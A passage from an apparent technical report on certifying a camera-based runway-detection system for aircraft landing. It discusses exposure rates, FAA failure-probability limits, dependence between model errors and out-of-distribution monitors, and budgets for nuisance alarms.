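The exposure rate E affects the answer as much as the detector does, and no detector test can measure it. The table gives the largest acceptable M at several exposure rates, with U still at 0.3 and no allowance for familiar inputs.

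| Encounters per approach | Largest M for a major failure condition | Largest M for a hazardous failure condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻² | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 0.033 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | No detector needed | 0.033 |

The FAA usually expects analysts to use a probability of 1 for any discrete condition that the manufacturer designed the airplane to handle. Its examples include Category III operations, which are landings in very low visibility. A manufacturer that wants approval to use the camera in fog therefore can't use the rarity of fog to reduce the calculated rate. If fog were missing from the training data, the first row of the table would apply, and the detector could miss only one unsafe encounter in 30,000 even for a major failure condition. Adding foggy images to the training data to lower U would be more realistic.

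For some other conditions, Appendix E of the circular lists probabilities that analysts may use without further justification. The value for a crosswind above 20 knots during takeoff and landing is 10⁻² per flight, or 3 × 10⁻³ from a newer study. The appendix has no entries for fog, sun glare or a dirty lens. The closest parallel to an OOD condition may be flight into icing worse than the airplane's certified limits, for which there is no accepted standard data, according to the appendix. In such cases the manufacturer has to use a probability of 1 or justify a lower value with statistically valid data or service experience. The FAA advises agreeing on the data early.

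Even the accepted values can differ widely. For a "flight condition requiring stall warning", in which the aircraft comes close to losing lift, the appendix gives 10⁻² per flight from in-service observation. It also lists 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight from a later report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which updated the standard probabilities for the FAA. The new figure is 2,500 times lower, and the circular doesn't say that it replaces the old one. For stalls themselves, the two sources differ by a factor of 200.

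If a revision of that size made E 2,500 times lower than 10⁻³, the landing camera's detector could miss 83 percent of unsafe encounters and the unfamiliar-input part of the equation would still meet the hazardous limit. Engineers should therefore measure exposure as carefully as detection.

Exposure can also change after the system enters service. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) studied a car's traffic sign recognizer and modeled the probability of use outside its intended scope as growing over time, because streets change and authorities redesign signs. Airports similarly repaint runways and replace lights. Kläs and colleagues think statistics alone usually can't establish this probability, so they also use deliberately pessimistic expert estimates.

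### Estimating conditions nobody has recorded

Historical records can give the frequency of fog or low sun. They contain no entry for a condition that has yet to occur, but they can still help to estimate how often new conditions will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

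Suppose an airline assigns each of 10,000 approaches one kind of condition, and four kinds occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next approach has a new kind of condition is 4 ÷ 10,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁴.

This works because an approach picked at random from the records stands in for the next one the airline will fly. The chance that the picked approach's condition appears nowhere in the other 9,999 is 4 in 10,000, because only four approaches are unique.

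The substitution is reasonable only if future approaches resemble those in the records. We could learn little about summer or other airports from a winter of flights into one airport, and a hundred aircraft landing in the same fog bank don't provide a hundred independent observations. The answer also depends on the classification. If the airline split "low sun" into low sun on wet, dry and snowy runways, it would probably find more kinds that occurred only once.

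With 10,000 approaches, the smallest nonzero estimate is 10⁻⁴. If no kind occurred exactly once, the formula would give zero, which would mean only that the true figure is too low to detect with this many approaches. The method can reveal a serious gap in the records, but it needs very many approaches to support an exposure near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷.

An engineer also has no measured values of U and M for a condition that nobody has seen. If U and M were 0.3 and 0.05, as they are for known conditions, an exposure of 4 × 10⁻⁴ would add 6 × 10⁻⁶ to the rate. If every new condition caused an unsafe error and the detector missed them all, the same exposure would add 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the major limit.

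### When the model and the detector fail together

The equation is exact if M is the probability of a miss given both an encounter and an unsafe error. Engineers are more likely to have the share of all encounters that the detector misses. Using that share for M makes the result too low if misses are more common when the runway finder makes an unsafe error.

Suppose half of all encounters are with light haze and half with strong glare. In haze, the runway finder makes an unsafe error 10 percent of the time and the detector misses 1 percent of encounters. In glare, the figures are 50 and 9 percent. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.05, and their product is 0.015. But the probability of an error and a miss together is 0.1 × 0.01 in haze and 0.5 × 0.09 in glare, which averages 0.023. The rate for unfamiliar inputs therefore rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, which exceeds the FAA's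 allowance for a major failure condition even before adding the rate for familiar inputs.

The difference of 0.008 is the covariance of the two failures, which measures how far they tend to occur together:

P(error and miss) = P(error) × P(miss) + covariance

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses this identity to show that engineers overestimate the reliability of redundant AI agents when the agents tend to fail together. In its example of three agents, at least two of which must succeed, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 33.8 percent, while a calculation consistent with the measured association between pairs of agents gives about 37 percent. Pairwise data don't fully determine the failure probability for three components, so an engineer who added another check to the landing camera would need to know how often all three failed together.

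For the landing camera, dependence between errors and misses can raise the unfamiliar-input rate to at most 10⁻³ × 0.05, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, because an error and a miss can't occur together more often than misses occur. This limit is 3.3 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The possible increase is larger when the error and miss probabilities are both small. If U were 0.001, complete dependence would multiply the independent rate by 20.

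Engineers can test for dependence by comparing the detector's miss rate in encounters with an unsafe error to its miss rate in the rest. In the haze and glare example, 1,000 encounters would produce about 300 unsafe errors and 50 misses. About 23 of the misses would occur in the 300 encounters with an error (7.7 percent) and 27 in the other 700 (3.9 percent). The equation should use 7.7 percent for M.

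The detector's design gives further reasons to expect dependence. Many detectors compute their score from the runway finder's internal signals. If the network responds to a taxiway as it does to a runway, it can draw its box in the wrong place while the detector's score stays normal. A detector that measures brightness and edges directly from the image wouldn't have this weakness, but it would still use the same camera.

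A frozen camera could keep sending a clear picture from five seconds earlier. The runway finder would then calculate an outdated position, while the detector would receive a familiar image. If this happened once in a million approaches, it would add 10⁻⁶ to the rate, ten times the hazardous limit, however good the detector was on unfamiliar images. A separate check that successive frames differ would detect the freeze.

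The FAA's circular includes failures of sensors that supply several systems among its examples of common causes. Under its guidance, analysts should look for events that damage both a system and its safeguard, and should count any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For a catastrophic failure condition, one camera fault that both corrupts the position and prevents the alarm would therefore be unacceptable, however unlikely it is.

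### A simple second channel that may be perfect

Safety engineers have faced this problem with conventional software. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input is more likely to be hard and the other program is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will generally fail together more often than once in a million demands.

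Littlewood and Rushby propose a way around this when one channel is simple enough that it might contain no dangerous faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a failure probability no worse than 10⁻³ per demand. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler. They call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail critically however long it operates.

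Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Both have to fail for the system to fail. If B is perfect, the system is safe, so the danger comes only from cases in which B is imperfect and A fails. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B misses every one of A's failures. They then get:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid here because B's imperfection is a property of its design and doesn't change from one input to the next. Once both probabilities are known, A's failure on a hard input gives no further information about whether B contains a fault. The same reasoning doesn't apply to multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect channels, because both rates vary with the difficulty of the input.

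In practice, assessors have to judge the two probabilities, and a reason to doubt one channel may also be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such shared problems, which gives C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). They think C could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷ but suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value.

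The landing camera's runway finder makes 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ unsafe errors per approach. If assessors put the probability that a simple second channel is imperfect at 10⁻³, multiplying the two gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. With C at 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.03 × 10⁻⁵, which is about the major limit, and almost all of it comes from C. With C at 10⁻⁷, the total is 4.1 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the FAA's allowance of three times the hazardous limit. Failures of B's hardware would add to these totals, since Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware out for simplicity.

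An OOD detector can't serve as the possibly perfect channel because OOD detectors routinely miss some unfamiliar images. Even one failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and engineers must then replace the channel entirely. A better candidate would be a simple program that compares the position estimated from the camera with one from satellite navigation and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set distance. Engineers could state its requirements precisely and might prove that its code meets them. It would still fail if both positions were wrong in the same way, or if the set distance were too large.

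Sensors can also undermine this approach. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330's software mishandled false spikes in data on the angle between the wing and the airflow. That software had no backup of a different design. They conclude that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure in a system that otherwise has diverse channels.

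Later papers address the two judgements that assessors must make. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a follow-up on "quasi-perfect" channels, Xingyu Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues warn that an assessor's beliefs about A and B will not be independent. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating record of similar earlier systems to support a claim about B, but a new kind of landing monitor would have little such record.

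*Safe AI* (2022) applies the assumption in the opposite way. It treats everything except the learned perception unit as possibly perfect and assumes that only a faulty perception unit can cause a failure. The probability of system failure is then the probability that the unit is faulty times the probability that such a fault leads to a safety violation. This simplifies the calculation, but for the landing camera it would leave dead detectors and frozen images out of the total.

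### Comparison with an equation for road vehicles

The equation that Kläs and colleagues derived for learned components also has separate parts for familiar and unfamiliar inputs:

P(safety violation) ≤ T × (1 − O − D) + O × (1 − G)

T is an upper bound on the rate of safety-related failures in testing, and O is the probability that the component operates outside its intended scope. Runtime checks catch a share D of in-scope failures and a share G of out-of-scope uses. An exact version of the equation would add T × O × D, which is usually negligible.

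In their example, a car has to recognize stop signs in Germany, and the target is at most 0.002 violations per use. They assume O is 0.0005 and that checks catch 30 percent of in-scope failures. They also assume that half of out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left the country, which satellite positioning detects 99 percent of the time, so G is 0.495. The failure rate in testing can then be as high as 0.0025. Without runtime checks, it would have to be 0.0015 or lower.

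The result is a probability per use and has no unit of time. For the landing camera, an engineer could treat each approach as one use and then apply the FAA's one-hour rule. The term T × (1 − O − D) corresponds to F × N, and O × (1 − G) corresponds to E × U × M with U set to 1.

Kläs and colleagues set U to 1 because infinitely many inputs lie outside the intended scope, and nobody can test a representative sample of them. With the landing camera's other values unchanged, using that value raises the rate for unfamiliar inputs from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the major limit.

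Kläs and colleagues also doubt that advanced OOD detectors should get any credit in the calculation. Engineers can measure such a detector's false alarm rate on familiar data, but they can't establish its detection rate without a representative set of unfamiliar data. The researchers recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and reserving numerical credit for checks with a measurable effect, such as satellite positioning. If the landing camera's detector gets no credit, M is also 1 and the rate equals the exposure, 10⁻³ per approach, which is a hundred times the major limit.

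This position is strongest for conditions that nobody has recorded. For known conditions such as fog, engineers can collect or simulate examples and measure how the runway finder and detector behave, so setting both U and M to 1 would discard useful evidence. A reasonable compromise is to use measured values for known conditions and 1 for the rest. Exposure to unrecorded conditions would then have to stay below 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach to meet even the major limit with the FAA's allowance, before counting any other errors.

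## Which misses to count: unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs

The rate equation needs the probability that no alarm comes in time when the runway finder makes an unsafe error. OOD tests measure something else, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector fails to flag, whether or not the runway finder gets them right. Any image falls into one of four cases:

| Image | Runway finder's answer | Correct response in an OOD test | Correct response for catching errors |
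|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | No flag | No flag |
| Familiar | Wrong | No flag | Flag |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Flag | No flag |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Flag | Flag |

The last two columns differ in the middle rows. If the runway finder puts its box in the wrong place on an ordinary clear day, an OOD test counts the detector as correct for not flagging the image. The test also counts a flag as correct when the runway finder is working well in an unusual haze, even though that flag would take away the crew's guidance. "Missed detection" can therefore mean a missed OOD image or a missed error, and a safety assessment needs to count the missed errors.

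Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers judge how safely a system will operate by the recall or accuracy of its OOD detector, and so treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

### The argument for counting errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's purpose is to discard wrong predictions and that researchers should evaluate it on that. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. Scope depends on the model, so retraining the runway finder would change it even with the same training images.

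They also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear starting point. When they brightened small photographs of ten kinds of object in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 percent. Any of these steps could mark the start of out-of-distribution inputs, and a detector's measured performance would depend on which one was chosen. It is much easier to agree on whether the classifier got a labelled photograph wrong.

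To see how much the difference between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs matters, researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and no familiar ones. They tested it on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each. Some datasets contained new kinds of object, some contained familiar pictures made brighter, blurred or pixelated, and some contained adversarial attacks, images altered to fool the network. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on the other two kinds of dataset, where it also discarded many correct predictions.

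The 7 percent depends on how many OOD images the test contains, and it would be far higher in service, where OOD images are rarer. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3 percent of familiar images and on every OOD image. If half the images are OOD, a perfect OOD detector catches 94 percent of the errors. If one image in a thousand is OOD, it catches fewer than 2 percent, because there are about 63 errors on familiar images for every error on an OOD image.

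The choice of test also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors on the same datasets. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the network's errors, but not the largest share of OOD images. Developers normally fit a detector to all the training images, including the few that the network still gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that leaving those out raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75 to 77 percent on average, with almost no change in precision.

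### What input checks are for

Engineers can count errors in a condition only if they have images of it and know the right answer for each. They have neither for a condition nobody has recorded, and Hodge and colleagues point out that collecting OOD examples can be expensive and dangerous, since some lead to serious accidents. Engineers can set the threshold for an input check using only familiar images.

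Input checks also matter because measured error rates may not apply to unfamiliar inputs. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean explains that a performance guarantee for a learned model holds only if the test data and the operational data come from the same distribution, and it therefore treats OOD detection as an essential part of the safety case. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) notes that no finite training set covers every feasible runway image, so the model may make unforeseen errors on new inputs.

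This is a good reason to have an input check, but it doesn't show that existing detectors can recognize unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors measure whether the model is uncertain or whether its internal signals look unusual, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat, because it never learned the features that would set an airplane apart. They also found that the features that best separated one OOD dataset from familiar images made detection worse on others.

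Some conditions may be impossible for any input check to detect. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) warns that monitoring in operation may not detect novel inputs within the conditions a model was designed for.

Improving OOD detection can also reduce a network's accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one network to be uncertain on a sample of OOD images, a common way to improve detection. Its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10 percent. For the landing camera, the same training might reduce missed OOD images but make the runway finder wrong more often.

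An output check tests for the error itself. Valentin and colleagues built one by adapting a method for checking satellite navigation. It measures how well the predicted key points agree with each other, given the runway's known shape. On ordinary validation images, the measure closely followed the distribution that theory predicts, which helps engineers choose a threshold. To simulate an error, the researchers moved the points for the far end of the runway 184 metres from their true locations. Because this kind of check relies on disagreement between points, it could miss an error that shifted them all together, as if the aircraft were somewhere else.

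The landing camera needs checks for both unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. An input check helps justify applying measured error rates in service, but engineers can use it to lower the calculated error rate only for errors they have shown it catches.

### Three monitors on one runway finder

Dario and colleagues measured this on a task close to the landing camera's. They used YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection network, to find the single runway in each of the same 2,212 synthetic images as before. A predicted box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least 70 percent of the area the two cover together. They count an image as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it.

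The researchers tested three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone, using position and attitude from other sensors. This is an operational design domain (ODD) monitor, called the "domain monitor" here to avoid confusion with OOD. The OOD monitor is the detector based on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The model-scope monitor examines the network's signals just before its output. During development, the researchers grouped the signals from correct detections and drew a boundary around each group. The monitor flags an image if its signals fall outside every boundary.

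The measures come from an overlapping team, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their general form, they compare how safe and how useful a system is with and without its monitor. Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, so the measures reduce to shares of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share that the runway finder got wrong and the monitor flagged.
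- Residual hazard is the share that the runway finder got wrong and the monitor did not flag.
- Availability cost is the share that the runway finder got right and the monitor flagged.

The share of errors missed is the residual hazard divided by the share of images with wrong outputs. For the OOD monitor, this is 16.1 ÷ 20.2, or 80 percent. The share of correct outputs lost is the availability cost divided by the share of images with correct outputs, which is 15.0 ÷ 79.8, or 19 percent.

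| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 77% | 20% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80% | 19% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 52% | 39% |

The OOD monitor flagged 20 percent of the wrong answers and 19 percent of the right ones. A monitor that flagged one image in five at random would have done about as well. This supports the rate equation's assumption that an OOD detector catches errors on familiar inputs only by chance. The model-scope monitor flagged the same share of wrong answers but fewer than half as many right ones.

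Together, the monitors caught 48 percent of errors. Most of the improvement from combining them comes from flagging more images, since three unrelated monitors with the same individual rates would catch about 51 percent of errors and reject 40 percent of right answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, which is true in the sense that they flag different images.

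Some of the lost availability comes from the choice of test images. The domain monitor flagged about a fifth of them because they showed the runway from outside the landing cone. An aircraft on a normal approach would stay inside the cone and cause few of those flags.

The 20.2 percent also combines two failure conditions. A missing box causes a loss of guidance, but simple software can detect that the box is missing. A box in the wrong place can lead to a wrong position. The network's published precision (86.9 percent) and recall (78.1 percent) imply that it drew about 0.90 boxes per image, so at least a tenth of the images had no box. An assessor would need a separate miss rate for each condition, and the published totals don't give them.

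### Why these percentages are not hourly rates

Multiplying the OOD monitor's residual hazard by the camera's 108,000 frames per hour gives about 17,400 wrong, unflagged frames per hour. This is not the number of dangerous events, which depends on how the errors are grouped. The test images come from 79 runways, an average of 28 each. The runway finder would be wrong on about 20 percent of images if it failed on every image of 16 runways and no others, or if it failed on one image in five at every runway. In the first case, an aircraft landing at one of the 16 runways would have bad guidance all the way down. In the second, later software might discard the isolated errors.

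A wrong box is also not necessarily unsafe. In the three-stage design, the software uses the box only to crop the image, and a box with 69 percent overlap might still contain all four corners of the runway.

The 80 percent can't stand in for the miss probability in the equation either, because that probability counts whole encounters rather than frames.

Guerin and colleagues showed how much the two ways of counting can differ. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector detects a person in its path. A monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if the detected objects appear implausibly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

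The monitor missed 24 percent of the object detector's errors when counted by frame, and reduced availability by only 6.5 percent. When counted by outcome, it prevented half of the accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80 percent, because one false flag was enough to end a run and lose the rest of its driving time. The figure of half is rough because only eight runs, about 15 percent, would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

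They found a similar gap with a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when they judged each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they judged the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous if there is no other, and taking guidance away late in an approach could be similarly risky.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends evaluating monitors within the whole system. Researchers can replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous outcomes it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily. For the landing camera, each scenario would be a complete approach.

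### A miss rate belongs to a mix of conditions

Dario and colleagues repeated their test with five kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The table gives the OOD monitor's results at medium severity, converted as before.

| Condition | Images wrong | Errors missed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 20.2% | 80% | 19% |
| Brightness | 45.1% | 1% | 98% |
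| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 24% | 79% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 85% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise (random speckle) | 60.0% | 0% | 100% |

The monitor missed no errors under Gaussian noise because it rejected every image. That is probably the right response when 60 percent of the runway finder's answers are wrong. But in medium fog, the runway finder was still right on 74 percent of images, and the monitor rejected about four-fifths of those correct answers.

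Under medium frosted blur, the monitor flagged about 16 percent of the images the runway finder got wrong and 22 percent of those it got right. Counting only the images with errors, rather than all blurred images, therefore raises the miss rate from 81 percent to 85 percent.

The monitor also missed a larger share of errors when the fog was lighter, with 63 percent missed in light fog, 24 percent in medium fog and 4 percent in heavy fog. The runway finder made fewer errors in light fog, but it still gave wrong answers that the monitor didn't flag on 15.3 percent of images, compared with 1.2 percent in heavy fog. A test that used only heavy fog would greatly overstate how well the monitor works in the mist that aircraft meet more often.

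To combine conditions, let w be the share of images in each condition, e the share of those images that are wrong and m the share of those errors that the monitor misses. Then:

share of errors missed overall = sum of (w × e × m) ÷ sum of (w × e)

Suppose 80 percent of images have medium Gaussian noise and 20 percent have medium frosted blur. Missed errors make up 0.8 × 0.600 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.386 × 0.847, or 6.5 percent of images. All errors make up 0.8 × 0.600 + 0.2 × 0.386, or 55.7 percent. The monitor therefore misses 12 percent of errors. Other mixes of the same published results give very different totals:

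| Mix of images | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| 80% Gaussian noise, 20% frosted blur | 12% |
| Equal parts of the five corruptions | 19% |
| 50% uncorrupted, 50% equal parts of the five | 38% |
| 20% Gaussian noise, 80% frosted blur | 61% |
| 99% uncorrupted, 1% equal parts of the five | 78% |

Every row uses the same runway finder and monitor, so a developer could report a miss rate of 19 or 78 percent just by choosing how many corrupted images to include.

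Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are averages over the conditions a system will meet, so they depend on how often each condition occurs. Researchers rarely know those frequencies, so they average over a test set instead. Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the test set is representative, and that the assumption would need strong justification in practice.

### A monitor tested in flight

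Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested monitors on a real six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi. They used its camera to detect people on the landing area, with mannequins in place of real people. Over 12 flights, they varied the altitude, speed and camera angle, recorded 6,993 images, and labelled 587 of them, chosen at random.

Across all the labelled images, the person detector found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. When the team kept only images taken within the design limits, such as an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, those figures rose to 87 and 96 percent. The detector still missed 13 percent of the mannequins in those images, and a monitor that checks only the design limits would not have flagged any of these misses.

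For the last flight, the team blurred the picture by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The amount of edges, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so any threshold between those values would have separated them perfectly. But the amount of edges is also one of the four properties in the OOD monitor that missed 85 percent of errors under medium frosted blur, so a good result on one kind of blur doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

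The DLR results don't provide a miss rate or false alarm rate for the rate equation. The precision and recall describe the person detector, not the monitor, and the team didn't report how many wrong outputs the monitor flagged or how many correct ones it rejected. The taped lens was one fault on one flight, which isn't enough to estimate how often such a fault would occur or how reliably the monitor would catch milder ones.

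## Setting a limit on nuisance alarms

The OOD monitor that Dario and colleagues tested flagged 19 percent of the runway finder's correct answers. No crew would accept guidance that dropped out that often. The FAA has no single maximum rate for unwanted alarms, so an engineer must set a limit based on what each alarm makes the crew do, and can then compare it with the limits for warning systems already in service.

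### False alerts and nuisance alerts

The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (AC 25.1322-1, 2010) sorts unwanted alerts by cause. A false alert is an incorrect alert caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed, but is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances. "False alert" is therefore narrower than "false alarm", which means any alarm raised when the condition it should report is absent.

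Suppose the landing camera's detector raises an alarm while the runway finder has the right position. The alarm is a false alert if a memory fault lowered the detector's threshold. It is a nuisance alert if the detector was working and glare on a familiar runway scored above the threshold. An alarm in an unusual haze that the runway finder handled well would usually be a nuisance alert too. Most of an OOD detector's unwanted alarms will be nuisance alerts, because the detector makes these mistakes even when nothing is broken.

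A manufacturer could argue that the alarm in haze is necessary because nobody has measured the runway finder's error rate there, but only if the crew can respond usefully, such as by checking the position against another source. Under the FAA's guidance, conditions that don't require the crew's awareness should not generate an alert.

Definitions of false and nuisance alerts vary slightly between documents. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval of a Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) defines a false alert as one that occurs when the system's threshold has not been exceeded, and a nuisance alert as one that results from an improperly set threshold. By these definitions, an alarm on an image whose score exceeds the threshold is never a false alert, and the way to fix a nuisance alert is to set a better threshold.

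Manufacturers have to minimize the effects of both kinds of alert. In paragraph 5.4.2 of AC 25.1309-1B, the FAA also asks them to assess both the loss of an alert, which is major by default, and "unwanted operation", such as nuisance alerts. Neither passage gives a maximum rate for nuisance alerts.

### What the alarm makes the crew do

The effect of the same flag could vary greatly with the cockpit design. It could light a caution, which in the FAA's scheme calls for immediate awareness but a less urgent response than a warning. The guidance would continue, and the pilots would check it against their other instruments. This would add slightly to their workload, so the minor class is a reasonable guide.

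The alarm could also disconnect the camera guidance, leaving the pilots to fly manually or switch to another source. That might still be minor in clear weather with the runway in sight, but late in an approach through cloud it would significantly increase their workload and probably count as major.

The airline could instead require a go-around whenever the alarm sounds. A limit can then start from how often crews already go around, as calculated below.

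The table assumes a fleet of 500 aircraft that makes 750,000 approaches a year. Each approach counts as one flight hour, so the limits are the same per approach and per flight hour.

| Effect of the alarm | Basis for the limit | Alarms per approach | Alarms per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution light, guidance continues | Minor | 10⁻³ | 750 |
| Forced go-around | A tenth of existing go-arounds | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | About 53 |
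| Guidance lost late in an approach through cloud | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 7 or 8 |

The severity classes formally apply to failure conditions. Applying them to nuisance alarms is an analogy, since a nuisance alarm may involve no failure or error, but the extra workload is the same whether a broken part or a badly chosen threshold caused the alarm.

An alarm labeled a nuisance can also be a serious event. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, propose a way to certify systems that steer small aircraft away from the ground. They assume that a nuisance alert needs no prompt action from the pilot, and they don't classify an alert as a nuisance if it could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome unless the pilot intervenes. Losing guidance close to the ground in cloud could lead to such an outcome, so the limit in the last row should apply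 even when the detector is working as designed.

### A budget based on go-arounds

The FAA lists the probability of a go-around as 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and tells analysts to treat one as part of normal operations. An extra go-around is therefore not an emergency, though it costs fuel and time and adds to the crew's workload. Suppose the manufacturer and the airline agree that the monitor may add a tenth to the existing number:

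7 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 7 × 10⁻⁵ alarms per approach

7 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 2,300 frames ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ per frame

The second line assumes that any flagged frame triggers an alarm and that frames are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. Under these assumptions, the limit is about 1.6 million times stricter than the 5 percent flag rate many papers use. If scores are normally distributed and the AUROC is 0.99, a detector set this strictly would catch fewer than 2 percent of OOD frames.

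Letting the monitor add a tenth to the current number of go-arounds is a judgement, not an FAA rule. Ten new systems that each used the same allowance would double the number of go-arounds, even though a tenth seems modest for one monitor.

The budget has to cover every nuisance alarm, including those in which the detector correctly recognizes an unfamiliar condition. In the worked example for the rate equation, the detector raises an alarm during an encounter on 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, and 70 percent of those alarms are unneeded because the runway finder is accurate:

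9.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.7 = 6.65 × 10⁻⁴ nuisance alarms per approach

This is nine and a half times the budget, not counting any alarms on familiar images. Catching more encounters would increase nuisance alarms slightly. A detector that caught every encounter would cause 7 × 10⁻⁴ nuisance alarms per approach, enough to double the number of go-arounds.

Raising the threshold would reduce these alarms, but the detector would miss more encounters. The manufacturer could instead make encounters rarer by training the runway finder on the most common unfamiliar conditions. Encounters would have to become about ten times rarer to fit the go-around budget. The manufacturer could also make the alarm's effect milder. If the alarm only lit a caution, the limit would be 10⁻³, and nuisance alarms during encounters would leave about a third of that for alarms on familiar images. The crew would then have to notice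 the caution and act on it when the position was wrong.

### Limits for existing warning systems

Terrain warning systems compare an aircraft's position and flight path with a map of the ground. Under the FAA's 2000 guidance, the probability of a false caution or warning must not exceed 10⁻⁴ per flight hour for an installed system, and the underlying equipment standard sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ for the equipment alone. The 10⁻⁴ limit covers only alerts due to "undetected or latent failures", so it excludes nuisance alerts from a system that is working correctly.

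That restriction is easy to overlook. While the guidance was in draft, a commenter asked the FAA to clarify that a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour referred to undetected failures.

The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012), a later version of the equipment standard, classifies false terrain warnings from a computer malfunction as major. It classifies a loss of the function as minor if the crew knows about it and major if they don't. It requires manufacturers who depart from an older set of warning criteria to minimize the rate of nuisance alerts, but doesn't set a number for this requirement.

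Traffic systems have a similar limit. When another aircraft comes too close, they issue a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb or descend. LeClair and colleagues quote FAA guidance that limits false advisories to 10⁻⁴ per flight hour near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route, again counting only those caused by a system failure.

An automatic ground collision avoidance system is a closer parallel to an alarm that disconnects guidance, because it takes control of the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how one saved an F-16 in May 2016 after a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

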